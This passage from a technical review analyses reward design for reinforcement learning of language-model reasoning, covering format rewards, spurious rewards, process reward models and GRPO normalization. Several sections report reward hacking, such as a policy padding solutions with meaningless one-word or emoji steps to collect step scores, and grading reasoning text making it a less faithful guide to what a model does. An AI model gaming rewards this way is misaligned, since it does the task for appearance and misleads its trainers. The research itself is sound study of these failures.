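Layout also matters in search agents, which alternate between reasoning and looking things up, because the surrounding software must recognize a search request in the model's text before it can run the search. A model can still learn the right layout without a format reward. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) reports that earlier work had trained such agents with outcome rewards alone, and it treats format rewards as an optional addition whose value needs testing. An agent that garbles its search requests gets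 no results and will tend to answer badly, so an outcome reward gives it some incentive to use the right layout.

### Gains from format alone, or from random rewards

A format reward can raise a model's scores even when correct answers earn no reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards that contained little or no information about the right answer. The format reward gave credit for any response with a boxed expression. Another reward was random, and a third gave credit only for matching an incorrect answer. The table shows the gains they reported on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

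| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Boxed expression only | 13.8 |

The figures changed as the work developed. Co-author Nathan Lambert reported gains of 19.8 points for the format reward and 15.8 for the random one in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, gained little or nothing from such rewards.

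The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to a bias in GRPO that strengthens whatever the model already strongly prefers to do. Without such a bias, the pushes up and down on a response's probability should cancel out on average, because random rewards have no connection with the responses.

Clipping can make common choices more common over many random updates. Suppose clipping stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved 20% from its old value. A probability of 0.9 can fall by 20% but can't rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1. Clipping therefore blocks some updates that would make this token less likely but none that would make it more likely. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy and doesn't extract useful information from the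 rewards.

Qwen2.5-Math often writes out its solutions as Python-like code, without running it. According to a blog summary of *Spurious Rewards*, the 7-billion-parameter model did this on 65% of problems before training and on over 90% afterwards, whatever the reward. Its solutions are more often correct when written this way, so using code more often raises its accuracy. Llama and OLMo models either don't write such code or do worse when they do.

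### Disputed baselines and contaminated tests

Some of the apparent gains may come from low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what the untrained model can do with a good prompt. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a review on the chip company's research blog, subtracts about 15 points from each gain to correct the baseline. That leaves about 15 points from rewarding correct answers, 10 from rewarding incorrect ones, 5 from random rewards and roughly none from the format reward.

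This correction is a rough estimate, but the results in *SimpleRL-Zoo* are consistent with it. Zeng and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 63.6% on MATH-500, and training that rewarded only correct answers raised its score to 80.2%. That 16.6-point gain is close to Graphcore's figure for correct answers and far below the 29.1 points that Shao and colleagues reported, though the comparison is inexact because the training data differed. If the correction is about right, the format reward produced little improvement that a better prompt couldn't have.

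Other researchers suspect contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during pretraining. Web data can include code repositories that store benchmark problems with their solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination makes such results unreliable, and tests both random rewards and rewards that favor wrong answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers, which it says switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

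*Spurious Rewards Paradox* treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which weakens the evidence for memorization. The model could also have improved because it started using a better method, such as code. Without separate evidence that the questions leaked, this definition assumes part of what the analysis is meant to prove.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* offers some evidence against contamination, since its training datasets aren't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But the model may still have seen the test problems. Contamination and a preference for code could both contribute, because a model may have memorized some answers and also solve unfamiliar problems better with code.

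The dispute affects how to interpret the other format experiments, because the judge ablation and the polyGRPO ablation both used only Qwen models. Each compared two trained models that differed in the format term, so any general benefit of GRPO should appear in both models. The comparison with the untrained model is weaker evidence, because almost any reward might have produced the gain. A format term also changes which rollouts GRPO reinforces, and on Qwen this could amplify a useful habit that other models lack. Repeating the ablation on Llama or OLMo would help rule this out, as would a control run that replaces the format point with a random bonus.

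### Conditions that reconcile the results

Differences in how often models' correct answers already have the required layout explain much of the conflict. Suppose a policy solves a problem 30% of the time but uses the layout in only 10% of its correct solutions. Under a gate, its chance of earning a reward falls from 30% to 3%, and the share of groups of eight rollouts in which none earns a reward rises from 6% to 78%. If it uses the layout in 95% of its correct solutions, that share is only about 7%, so the gate removes very little of the training signal.

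Llama-3.1-8B was in the worse position because it followed the format poorly and the penalty ranked its correct but unboxed answers below wrong boxed ones. The judge and the polyGRPO models in the ablations had already learned to follow instructions, and the judge had also been trained on the required layout. As long as the checker could read a correct answer, their format terms never ranked it below a wrong one. Under those conditions, a format reward mostly helps preserve behavior that the answer check ignores.

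Ring-Zero's smaller model shows that a base model can benefit too, if the rule targets a fault that is stopping it from learning. Qwen-2.5-7B is an exception to this pattern because it followed the format and still got worse late in training. High compliance at the start therefore doesn't guarantee that a harsh penalty is safe.

None of these experiments varied the size of the format term while keeping the model and layout the same, so they don't show how large a bonus or penalty can safely be. But if the reward is the sum of a format term and a correctness term, the format term should be worth less than a correct answer, so that a correct response in the wrong layout still scores higher than a wrong response in the right one.

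Before training, developers can sample a few hundred responses and count the correct answers that the format rule would reject. If it would reject many, a simpler layout or a more lenient checker is likely to be safer than a penalty. Developers can also look for missing reasoning and text after the answer, which a better checker won't fix. They need to repeat these counts during training, because Ring-Zero's endless text and the judge's suspected shortcuts both developed as the policy learned what the reward allowed.

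## Rewarding the steps of reasoning compared with rewarding the answer

A format reward can make a model show its working, but it gives the same credit to "7 × 12 = 84" and "7 × 12 = 74". Process rewards can score these steps differently only if there is a reliable way to judge each step.

### Where step scores come from

Human labels are the most direct source of step-level feedback. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI paid people to mark each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. When choosing solutions to label, the researchers favored those that their current process reward model (PRM) rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because each contained a mistake the PRM had missed. However, *DeepSeekMath* reports that about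 20% of the labels in PRM800K are incorrect.

A program can instead compare each step with a reference solution. This takes little further work once someone has written the solution, but it gives no credit for a correct step that the reference doesn't contain.

Another automatic method, like VinePPO, samples several continuations from each step to estimate the chance of success. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) samples eight continuations and labels the step correct if any of them reaches the right answer. This measures whether the model can still reach the answer, which isn't the same as whether the step is correct. If the model notices and repairs a wrong multiplication in 20% of its continuations, the wrong step is labeled correct with probability 1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 83%. On a hard problem where continuations from a correct step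 succeed only 5% of the time, the correct step is labeled correct with probability 1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%.

Step scores can also come from a model that has only seen final results. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) calls this an implicit PRM. Training adjusts a language model π_φ so that its probability for a whole response, relative to a reference model π_ref, is high for correct responses and low for wrong ones. The logarithm of that ratio is a sum over tokens, so each token gets its own score:

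r_t = β log [π_φ(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here x is the problem, y_<t is the text so far and β is a constant. A token scores well if the trained model assigns it a higher probability than the reference model does. The experiments used 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and adding step labels did not improve the results further.

The other methods also need a rule for where one step ends and the next begins. Some systems avoid needing this rule by scoring every token, while others merge neighboring steps, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes.

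### Choosing among finished answers

Developers can use a PRM without training the policy on its scores. In reranking, a fixed model writes many solutions and the PRM picks one, so the PRM does not affect what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, the PRM's scores change what the policy writes. Pan and colleagues explain that the policy gradually moves toward text unlike the PRM's training data, where the scores are least reliable.

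The best-known result for PRMs comes from reranking. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions step by step. They used a PRM to estimate the probability that each step was correct, then chose the solution with the highest product of these probabilities. The chosen solutions were right on 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

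The training sets for the two large reward models weren't comparable, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on smaller ones. They used the large PRM to label the same solutions either step by step or as a whole, and the step labels again produced the better reward model. This is good evidence about how to train a reward model, but it doesn't show what happens when a policy learns from the reward model's scores, because they deliberately left out reinforcement learning of the model that wrote the solutions.

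An earlier DeepMind study, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), did include it. The study used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. Human raters also looked for mistakes in solutions that reached the right answer. "Few-shot" in the table means training started from a base model with five examples in its prompt.

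| Training | How the answer was chosen from 96 samples | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, then RL on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Few-shot, then RL on final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
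| SFT, then RL on final answers | Outcome reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| SFT, then RL with outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then RL with PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Researchers often cite this study as finding that process supervision gives similar answer accuracy with fewer reasoning errors. That finding comes from the first four rows, where "process supervision" means imitating human-written solutions. The last two rows compare process and outcome reward models in reinforcement learning, and the results are nearly the same.

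Reranking accounts for much of the drop in reasoning errors. Replacing the majority vote with an outcome reward model cut the fine-tuned model's rate of faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 4.4% without further training the policy. The small differences between rates at or below 4.4% are uncertain, since each rate comes from 200 solutions and the raters often disagreed. The 3.4% rate, for example, could be from 0% to 6.8%, depending on whether a mistake counts when only one rater saw it.

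The outcome reward model may have done so well because it had learned to recognize bad steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed more closely with human step labels than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. They caution that this result may be specific to their dataset, but it is consistent with the later idea of extracting step scores from an outcome model.

Their form of reinforcement learning also gave the policy little opportunity to exploit the PRM. The policy generated 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM selected one, and the process repeated for up to 15 steps. The policy then trained on the selected solutions. The PRM's scores were used only to compare candidates for the same step and were never summed across steps, so a solution got no extra reward for being longer.

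### From step scores to an update

*DeepSeekMath* introduced two versions of GRPO, one that uses outcome scores and one that uses step scores. The step version pools the scores of all steps in a group of rollouts, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps in the same rollout.

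Suppose two attempts at the baker problem both end in 15. The first multiplies correctly and then subtracts wrongly, and its steps score 0.9 and 0.1. The second multiplies wrongly and then subtracts correctly from the wrong number, and its steps both score 0.2. The four scores have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.32.

| Step | Score | Normalized score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 × 12 = 84" | 0.9 | +1.72 | +0.94 |
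| "84 − 59 = 15" | 0.1 | −0.78 | −0.78 |
| "7 × 12 = 74" | 0.2 | −0.47 | −0.94 |
| "74 − 59 = 15" | 0.2 | −0.47 | −0.47 |

An outcome reward would provide no signal here, but the step scores make the correct multiplication more likely and the other three steps less likely.

In *DeepSeekMath*, the process version did better than the outcome version on two mathematics benchmarks with a fine-tuned model of 1.3 billion parameters, though the paper shows this only in a graph. Both versions used learned reward models, so the comparison doesn't show whether scoring the steps would work better than checking the answer directly.

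### Earning reward by adding steps

Gao and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward and found that using raw step scores could ruin training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems using PPO. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its score from a process reward model (PRM), between 0 and 1. The policy learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem, and eventually wrote steps of just one word or an emoji.

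In one example, the task is to find the tenth term of a sequence. The response begins with vague steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which the PRM scores at 0.98 and 0.96. Later steps such as "Step nothing" score between 0.1 and 0.2. The whole response earns 146.42 points. The PRM correctly gave the later steps low scores, but those scores are still positive, and 25 steps at 0.2 earn as much as a correct answer. The problem therefore comes partly from adding up the scores.

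Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clipping sets a threshold η and replaces each score p_k with

min(p_k − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold adds nothing to the reward, and one that scores below it reduces the reward, so padding a solution can no longer raise the total. With a threshold of 0.5, a meaningless step that scores 0.2 lowers the reward by 0.3.

The other remedy, called Delta, gives each step the difference between its own score and the next one, p_k − p_(k+1). The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing, because the answer check already covers it. In a solution with K steps, the rewards from step k onwards add up to

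(p_k − p_(k+1)) + (p_(k+1) − p_(k+2)) + … + p_(K−1) = p_k

Each step before the last therefore gets credit for its own score, however many steps follow. As in potential-based shaping, the sum telescopes, and the total for a solution is the score of its first step. The policy can change that score, so Delta lacks the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

| Reward for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Accuracy on MATH |
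|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Answer + outcome reward model | 30.57% |
| Answer + raw step scores, after one epoch | 11.16% |
| Answer + normalized step scores, after two epochs | 29.66% |
| Answer + normalized step scores, after five epochs | 12.36% |
| Answer + clipped step scores | 30.30% |
| Answer + Delta | 30.68% |
| Answer + clipping and Delta | 31.44% |

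Using the raw scores lowered accuracy by more than 19 points, while the best remedy improved on the answer check by less than one point. With 5,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so that gain could be due to chance. The gain was slightly larger, from 27.05% to 28.20%, when the researchers sampled answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token.

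Normalizing the scores only delayed the collapse. With normalized scores, below-average steps reduce the total reward, but a policy can still increase it by adding steps that score above average.

Gao and colleagues also trained five other Qwen models with 1.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. Adding clipped Delta rewards to the answer reward improved every measure they report except one model's accuracy when it picks the most likely token at each step. The gains were often small. For example, the strongest 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.30% before training and 83.38% after.

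The same failure occurs in diffusion language models, which produce text by repeatedly refining a whole passage. *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (2025) reports that rewards from a pretrained PRM rose steadily during training while accuracy did not improve. Results from other groups thus support DeepSeek's objection that training on a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, although clipping and Delta can prevent the collapse.

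### Retraining the judge or counting only the worst step

PRIME and PURE, two methods from 2025, address different weaknesses of summed scores. Wang and colleagues describe both.

PRIME retrains its PRM on the policy's latest responses throughout training. It can do this because the PRM is implicit, so retraining it requires only labels for which responses reached the right answer. If the policy starts to repeat a phrase that the PRM overrates, and the phrase turns up in wrong answers, retraining should lower the phrase's score. PRIME adds the PRM's token scores to the outcome reward and compares each rollout with the average of the others. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) presents PRIME as the step that took implicit scores from evaluating responses to training the policy.

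PURE changes how the scores combine. It finds the step with the lowest score and gives that score to every step up to and including it, while later steps get nothing. If three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8, an ordinary sum credits the first step with 1.9 and PURE credits it with 0.2. Adding 25 meaningless steps at 0.2 would raise the sum by 5 but leave the minimum unchanged.

Using the minimum suits derivations, because a derivation is only as good as its weakest step. It also discourages extra steps, which a sum would encourage, because they can lower the minimum but never raise it. A solution with very few steps is therefore safer. PURE also rewards correct answers, which should counter this incentive on problems that require several steps.

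### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

If an answer check is reliable but sometimes gives no signal, a PRM could provide one only in those cases. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) tested this with GRPO in *VeriGate*. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate uses only the answer check. When every answer is wrong, it switches to scores from a PRM. When every answer is right, it does nothing.

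Models often fail every attempt at a problem. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did so on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. One epoch of ordinary GRPO lowered these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

Agrawal and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter PRM for both. The table gives unweighted averages of their results on six mathematics benchmarks.

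| Reward | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only, GRPO | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Answer only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% | not reported |
| Product of PRM scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Product of PRM scores, only when all answers fail | 26.7% | not reported |
| VeriGate's step scores on every problem | 21.7% | not reported |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

VeriGate improved on GRPO by 3.0 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of the relative improvements on each benchmark, which weight low-scoring benchmarks heavily. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from one competition benchmark, AMC, where its score rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. The larger model's biggest relative gain was on AIME, where its score rose from 6.67% to 10%, a difference of one problem in 30.

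The restriction to failed groups seems to matter most. Using the product of PRM scores, it raised the average from 10.0% to 26.7%, and VeriGate's more detailed credit assignment added only about a point. Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, achieved more than half of VeriGate's gain over GRPO and scored higher on MATH-500. Each setting has only one reported score, so differences of about a point are too small to rank these methods.

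The way VeriGate assigns credit also brings back some of the old problem with length. For each step, it adds up the scores of that step and all later ones, then normalizes these sums by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* normalizes the scores first and then adds them up. Suppose two failed attempts have two and four steps, and every step scores 0.5. Under *DeepSeekMath*'s order, all the normalized scores are zero, and so are the advantages. Under VeriGate's, the sums are 1.0 and 0.5 for the short attempt and 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 for the long one. The first step of the long attempt gets an advantage of +1.72 and the first step of the short attempt gets −0.16, although the PRM scored them equally.

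Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy can't gain by shifting or scaling all the sums for a problem in the same way. The proof doesn't cover extra steps, because they change the sums for only one attempt. The gate limits the effect of extra steps by using the PRM only in groups without a correct answer.

The paper's evidence on reward hacking is mixed. Responses were scored with the PRM used in training and with Math-Shepherd, a separate PRM. The model trained on the product of PRM scores got 0.51 from the training PRM but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd, a clear sign that it had learned the training PRM's quirks. VeriGate's responses got 0.20 and 0.14. But the two models' answers were correct only 1.7% and 1.6% of the time in this comparison, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score did not come with more correct answers.

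The gate also relies on the PRM where the PRM is likely to be least accurate, because groups in which every attempt fails come mostly from hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues found that PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but poorly on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions scored low.

### Ranking the wrong answers against one another

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) presents PROGRS, a method that uses step scores on every problem but is meant to stop a fluent wrong answer from competing with a right one. PROGRS computes the usual GRPO advantage from the answer check and adds λ times S, a process score for the whole response. If the answer is wrong, it first subtracts from S the average process score of the wrong answers in the group.

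In their example, a model has to maximize an expression in four variables. It wrongly assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, though the correct maximum is (1 + √5)/4. The reasoning is orderly and gets a process score of 0.736. The average process score for wrong answers in the group is 0.643, so this one gets a bonus of only 0.093 before weighting.

To penalize uneven reasoning, PROGRS also divides the steps into groups of three and lowers the process score when the PRM's ratings vary widely within a group. The next table compares accuracy on MATH-500 and AMC for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In this comparison, DAPO rewards only the answer.

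| Training | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 8 rollouts | 68.4% | 48.8% |
| DAPO, 16 rollouts | 69.7% | 52.0% |
| PROGRS, 8 rollouts | 74.9% | 59.0% |
| PROGRS without the penalty for uneven reasoning | 71.8% | 50.5% |
| PROGRS without subtracting the average | 67.8% | 54.0% |

The gains on MATH-500 are large enough to take seriously. The averages are over ten runs, but according to a figure caption, the spread is variation between evaluation runs. If each row reports one trained model evaluated ten times, the results don't show how much the scores would change if training were repeated.

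Rezaei Ravari and colleagues subtract the average only from wrong answers, which widens the gap between wrong and right answers and is equivalent to increasing the reward for a correct answer. They argue that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces noise, but that would be true if they subtracted the same number from every response in the group. The wider gap could explain much of the seven-point drop on MATH-500 when they removed the subtraction. It also fits their finding that subtracting a common average from all responses gave 63.8% with four rollouts, while PROGRS gave 74.1%. A run with raw process scores and a larger answer reward would show whether the ranking of wrong answers contributes anything itself.

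Three other ways of using the PRM with four rollouts scored between 60.9% and 65.7% on MATH-500. All were below the answer-only baseline with eight rollouts, though the paper has no answer-only run with four. Whether the PRM helps evidently depends on how its scores are used in the update.

PROGRS did less well against the baselines on a larger model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 81.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.3% for the better answer-only baseline. But that baseline scored 66.0% on AMC, compared with 57.0% for PROGRS, and was slightly ahead on both AIME tests. Averaged over all six benchmarks, PROGRS was 4.1 points ahead of the better baseline at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.5 points behind at 7 billion.

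VeriGate's advantage also shrank as the policy grew, from 3.0 points to 1.6. One plausible reason is that both studies used a 7-billion-parameter PRM throughout, which was several times the size of the small policies but not of the larger ones. Gao and colleagues built each PRM from the same model as the policy, and their gain in the 1.5-billion-parameter ablation was under a point. Step scores may therefore help small models partly by transferring knowledge from a larger model. Testing this would require training the same policy with PRMs of several sizes.

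Running the process reward model (PRM) that judges the steps also takes computation. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues highlight that PROGRS needs half as many rollouts as the larger baseline, but they acknowledge that their efficiency figures don't fully count the PRM's computation, which could add substantially to the total for training.

Other results also vary with the method of process supervision. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 43.6% for its own method, 41.0% for answer-only GRPO, and 39.1% for S-GRPO, another process-supervised method. Its method also produced responses about 11% shorter than those of answer-only GRPO.

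### Matching a reference solution

The largest reported advantage for step rewards comes from the smallest model. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and five rollouts per problem. A program, rather than a PRM, computed the process reward. It compared the calculations in each response with those in GSM8K's reference solution, and the reward was the share of the response's steps that matched. A response with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference lost points.

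| Weight on process reward | Weight on correct answer | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 53.75% |

The test had 1,319 problems, so the ten-point gap between process-only and answer-only training is far too large to be due to the choice of problems. It could still be due to chance in training, because Palandye and colleagues ran each setting with only one seed. They describe the gap as indicative only.

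The process reward also uses more information, since it requires a complete worked solution for each problem, while the answer-only reward requires just the final number. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution normally produces the answer, so "process-only" training also rewards getting the answer right. The result suggests that a very small model can benefit from worked solutions, but it doesn't show that a learned PRM would provide the same benefit. Supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions would have been a useful comparison.

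The reasoning seems to have become worse with process-only training. The abstract says that this training gave more valid steps and solution lengths closer to the reference, but the paper's results show the reverse. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically valid, compared with 40% for answer-only training and 56% for the untrained model. Their length differed from the reference by 6.49 steps on average, compared with 3.64 for answer-only training.

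Only 64% of the process-only model's steps matched the reference, compared with 77% after answer-only training and 79% before any training. This is even more puzzling, because the process reward was meant to increase almost exactly this share. The sample is small, but the result may mean that the training reward and the later measurement counted steps differently. The model trained with a 0.9 process weight did best, with 60% of its solutions valid and 84% of its steps matching the reference, so a small reward for the answer may have helped keep the reasoning sound.

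Palandye and colleagues attribute the low score at a process weight of 0.1 to conflicting signals, but the result is hard to explain under GRPO. When all five answers are right or all are wrong, only the process term differs between them, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels out its small weight. When some answers are right and others wrong, the answer term dominates. Training should therefore resemble process-only training on some problems and answer-only training on others, yet it did worse than either. Repeated runs would be needed to show whether the low score is real.

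### When a correct answer isn't enough

Checking the final line of a proof is useless because the question already states it, so the reward has to depend on the argument. Uesato and colleagues found faulty reasoning behind many correct answers even on ordinary word problems, and a proof with faulty reasoning is wrong.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (DeepSeek, 2025) trains one model to grade proofs and uses its grades to train another to write them. The grader gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fundamental flaw. A grader could give the right grade but list flaws that don't exist, so a further check rewards it for identifying real ones. The proof writer also assesses its own work and is rewarded for accurate assessments, which encourages it to find and fix mistakes before finishing. With a lot of computation at test time, the system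 reached gold-medal level on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The policy receives this reward once per proof, like an outcome reward, but computing it requires a learned judge that evaluates every step. The policy therefore has no incentive to accumulate step scores, but it may still learn to write flawed proofs that the judge scores highly.

Programs can do some of the checking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes work that uses formal verification tools to label steps for training a judge. Its own method instead checks each step by rule, using the input and output types that the step declares. This check needs no step labels, and there is no learned judge for the model to exploit. It can confirm that a step returns a number when the next step needs one, but a step that passes can still compute the wrong thing.

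Grading the text of a model's reasoning can also teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, which makes the text a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Process rewards don't always require grading this text. *DeepTool* (2026) trains a model that alternates between reasoning and calling tools, and it scores only the tool call at each step. Every rollout in a group continues from the same correct history, so GRPO compares different attempts at the same action. The stated purpose is to let the model try varied reasoning as long as it leads to the right call. Training still changes the ungraded reasoning, because its tokens share the advantage of the call that follows.

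## What happens when several reward terms are added together

Gao and colleagues added step scores to an answer reward, which either ruined training or slightly improved it, depending on how they combined the two terms. A composite reward can therefore fail because a term encourages the wrong behavior, or because the formula combining sound terms gives one of them far more influence than its designer intended.

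### When a small weight disappears

Suppose a reward gives 1 for a correct answer and w = 0.1 for the right layout. Rollout *i* then earns R_i = c_i + w·s_i, where c_i scores correctness and s_i scores layout. If every rollout in the group is wrong, c_i is the same for all of them and only the layout term varies. The group's standard deviation is then w times the standard deviation of the layout scores, σ_s, and GRPO's advantage is

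A_i = w(s_i − mean of s) / (w·σ_s) = (s_i − mean of s) / σ_s

When each group's rewards are divided by their standard deviation, a weight of 0.1 on the layout term keeps layout secondary only in groups with both right and wrong answers. If the answers are all right or all wrong, only the layout term can vary, so the division cancels its weight and layout alone determines the update, at full strength. At a success rate of 5% or 95%, about two thirds of groups of eight are all right or all wrong. Some software adds a small constant to the denominator, but this prevents the cancellation only if the layout term's spread is about as small as the constant.

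*ViRA* (2026), which trains models to examine large images, gives an example with 12 correct rollouts. If only one of them is penalized for an extra zoom, its advantage is −√11 ≈ −3.32, however small the penalty. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct gets −1. Training therefore discourages the extra zoom more than three times as strongly as the wrong answer.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves the same cancellation for groups of failed attempts and tests it on agents that earn a small extra reward for predictions. Across three weights on that extra reward, spanning a tenfold range, the largest advantages were about the same size. Training collapsed at every weight, so lowering it did not help.

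The effect isn't always so destructive. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains recommendation models on the share of people who named each recommended item. If one list in a group includes an item that only one of 40 people named, and the other lists match nothing, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One run with Llama-3.2-3B diverged after about 850 steps, but a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters trained well once the method also controlled length. Scaling by group helped that model, and the paper describes this amplification as a worst case. A layout rule that the policy learns early also has less time to do harm than a length score that keeps varying.

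### Terms that pull against each other

The denominator can also shrink when two terms vary in opposite directions. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the fact that the variance of a sum equals the sum of all the variances and covariances of its terms. The denominator is therefore larger when good scores on one term tend to come with good scores on another, and smaller when they tend to come with bad scores. A smaller denominator makes the advantages larger, and *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) warns that this can turn noise into large advantages.

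Suppose two of four attempts at the baker problem are correct but long, and the other two are wrong but short. If correctness earns 1 and brevity earns 0.9, the totals are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9. GRPO gives the correct attempts +1 and the wrong ones −1, the same advantages they would get if brevity earned nothing. Raising the brevity reward slightly, to 1.1, reverses the whole update, so the correct attempts get −1 and the wrong ones +1. In both cases, the size of the advantages doesn't show that the totals were nearly tied.

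### Different rewards, the same advantage

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related loss of information. Suppose GRPO samples two rollouts, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If their totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better rollout satisfies both requirements instead of one.

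Their alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalizes each term before adding:

A_i = Σ_k w_k · (r_{k,i} − mean of r_k) / (standard deviation of r_k)

Here r_{k,i} is rollout *i*'s score on term *k*, and w_k is that term's weight. GDPO then subtracts the mean advantage of the whole training batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so that adding more terms doesn't make the updates larger. The table leaves out this last step, which doesn't change the comparison.

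| First rollout | Second rollout | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither point | Correct only | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Neither point | Both points | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Format only | Both points | 1, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Correct only | Format only | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two rollouts, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between their total rewards. A larger group preserves more detail. For example, totals of 0, 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of −0.90, −0.90, +0.30 and +1.51, so the rollout that earns both points still has a much higher advantage than the rollout that earns one.

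At any group size, GRPO loses information about how much each reward term contributed to the total. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that rollouts with equal totals get equal advantages, whatever mix of terms produced them. Whether this is a defect depends on the designer's goal. If the weights express how much each quality is worth, two responses with the same total are equally good and should get the same advantage. Liu and colleagues show that GDPO produces many more distinct advantage values than GRPO, but adding random noise would also increase the number of distinct values.

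In one example, the paper also wrongly states that GDPO would give nonzero advantages to three rollouts that each total 1. The first two rollouts earn the first point, and the third earns the second. Because each rollout earns exactly one of the two points, its two normalized scores are opposites and add up to zero when the weights are equal.

The stronger argument for GDPO is that it restores the effect of the weights. Because it applies w_k after normalizing, a format term with a weight of 0.1 contributes a tenth as much as it would with a weight of 1, even when no other term varies. On the four long and short attempts above, a brevity weight of 0.9 gives advantages of ±0.1 before the batch step, which reflects how close the totals were.

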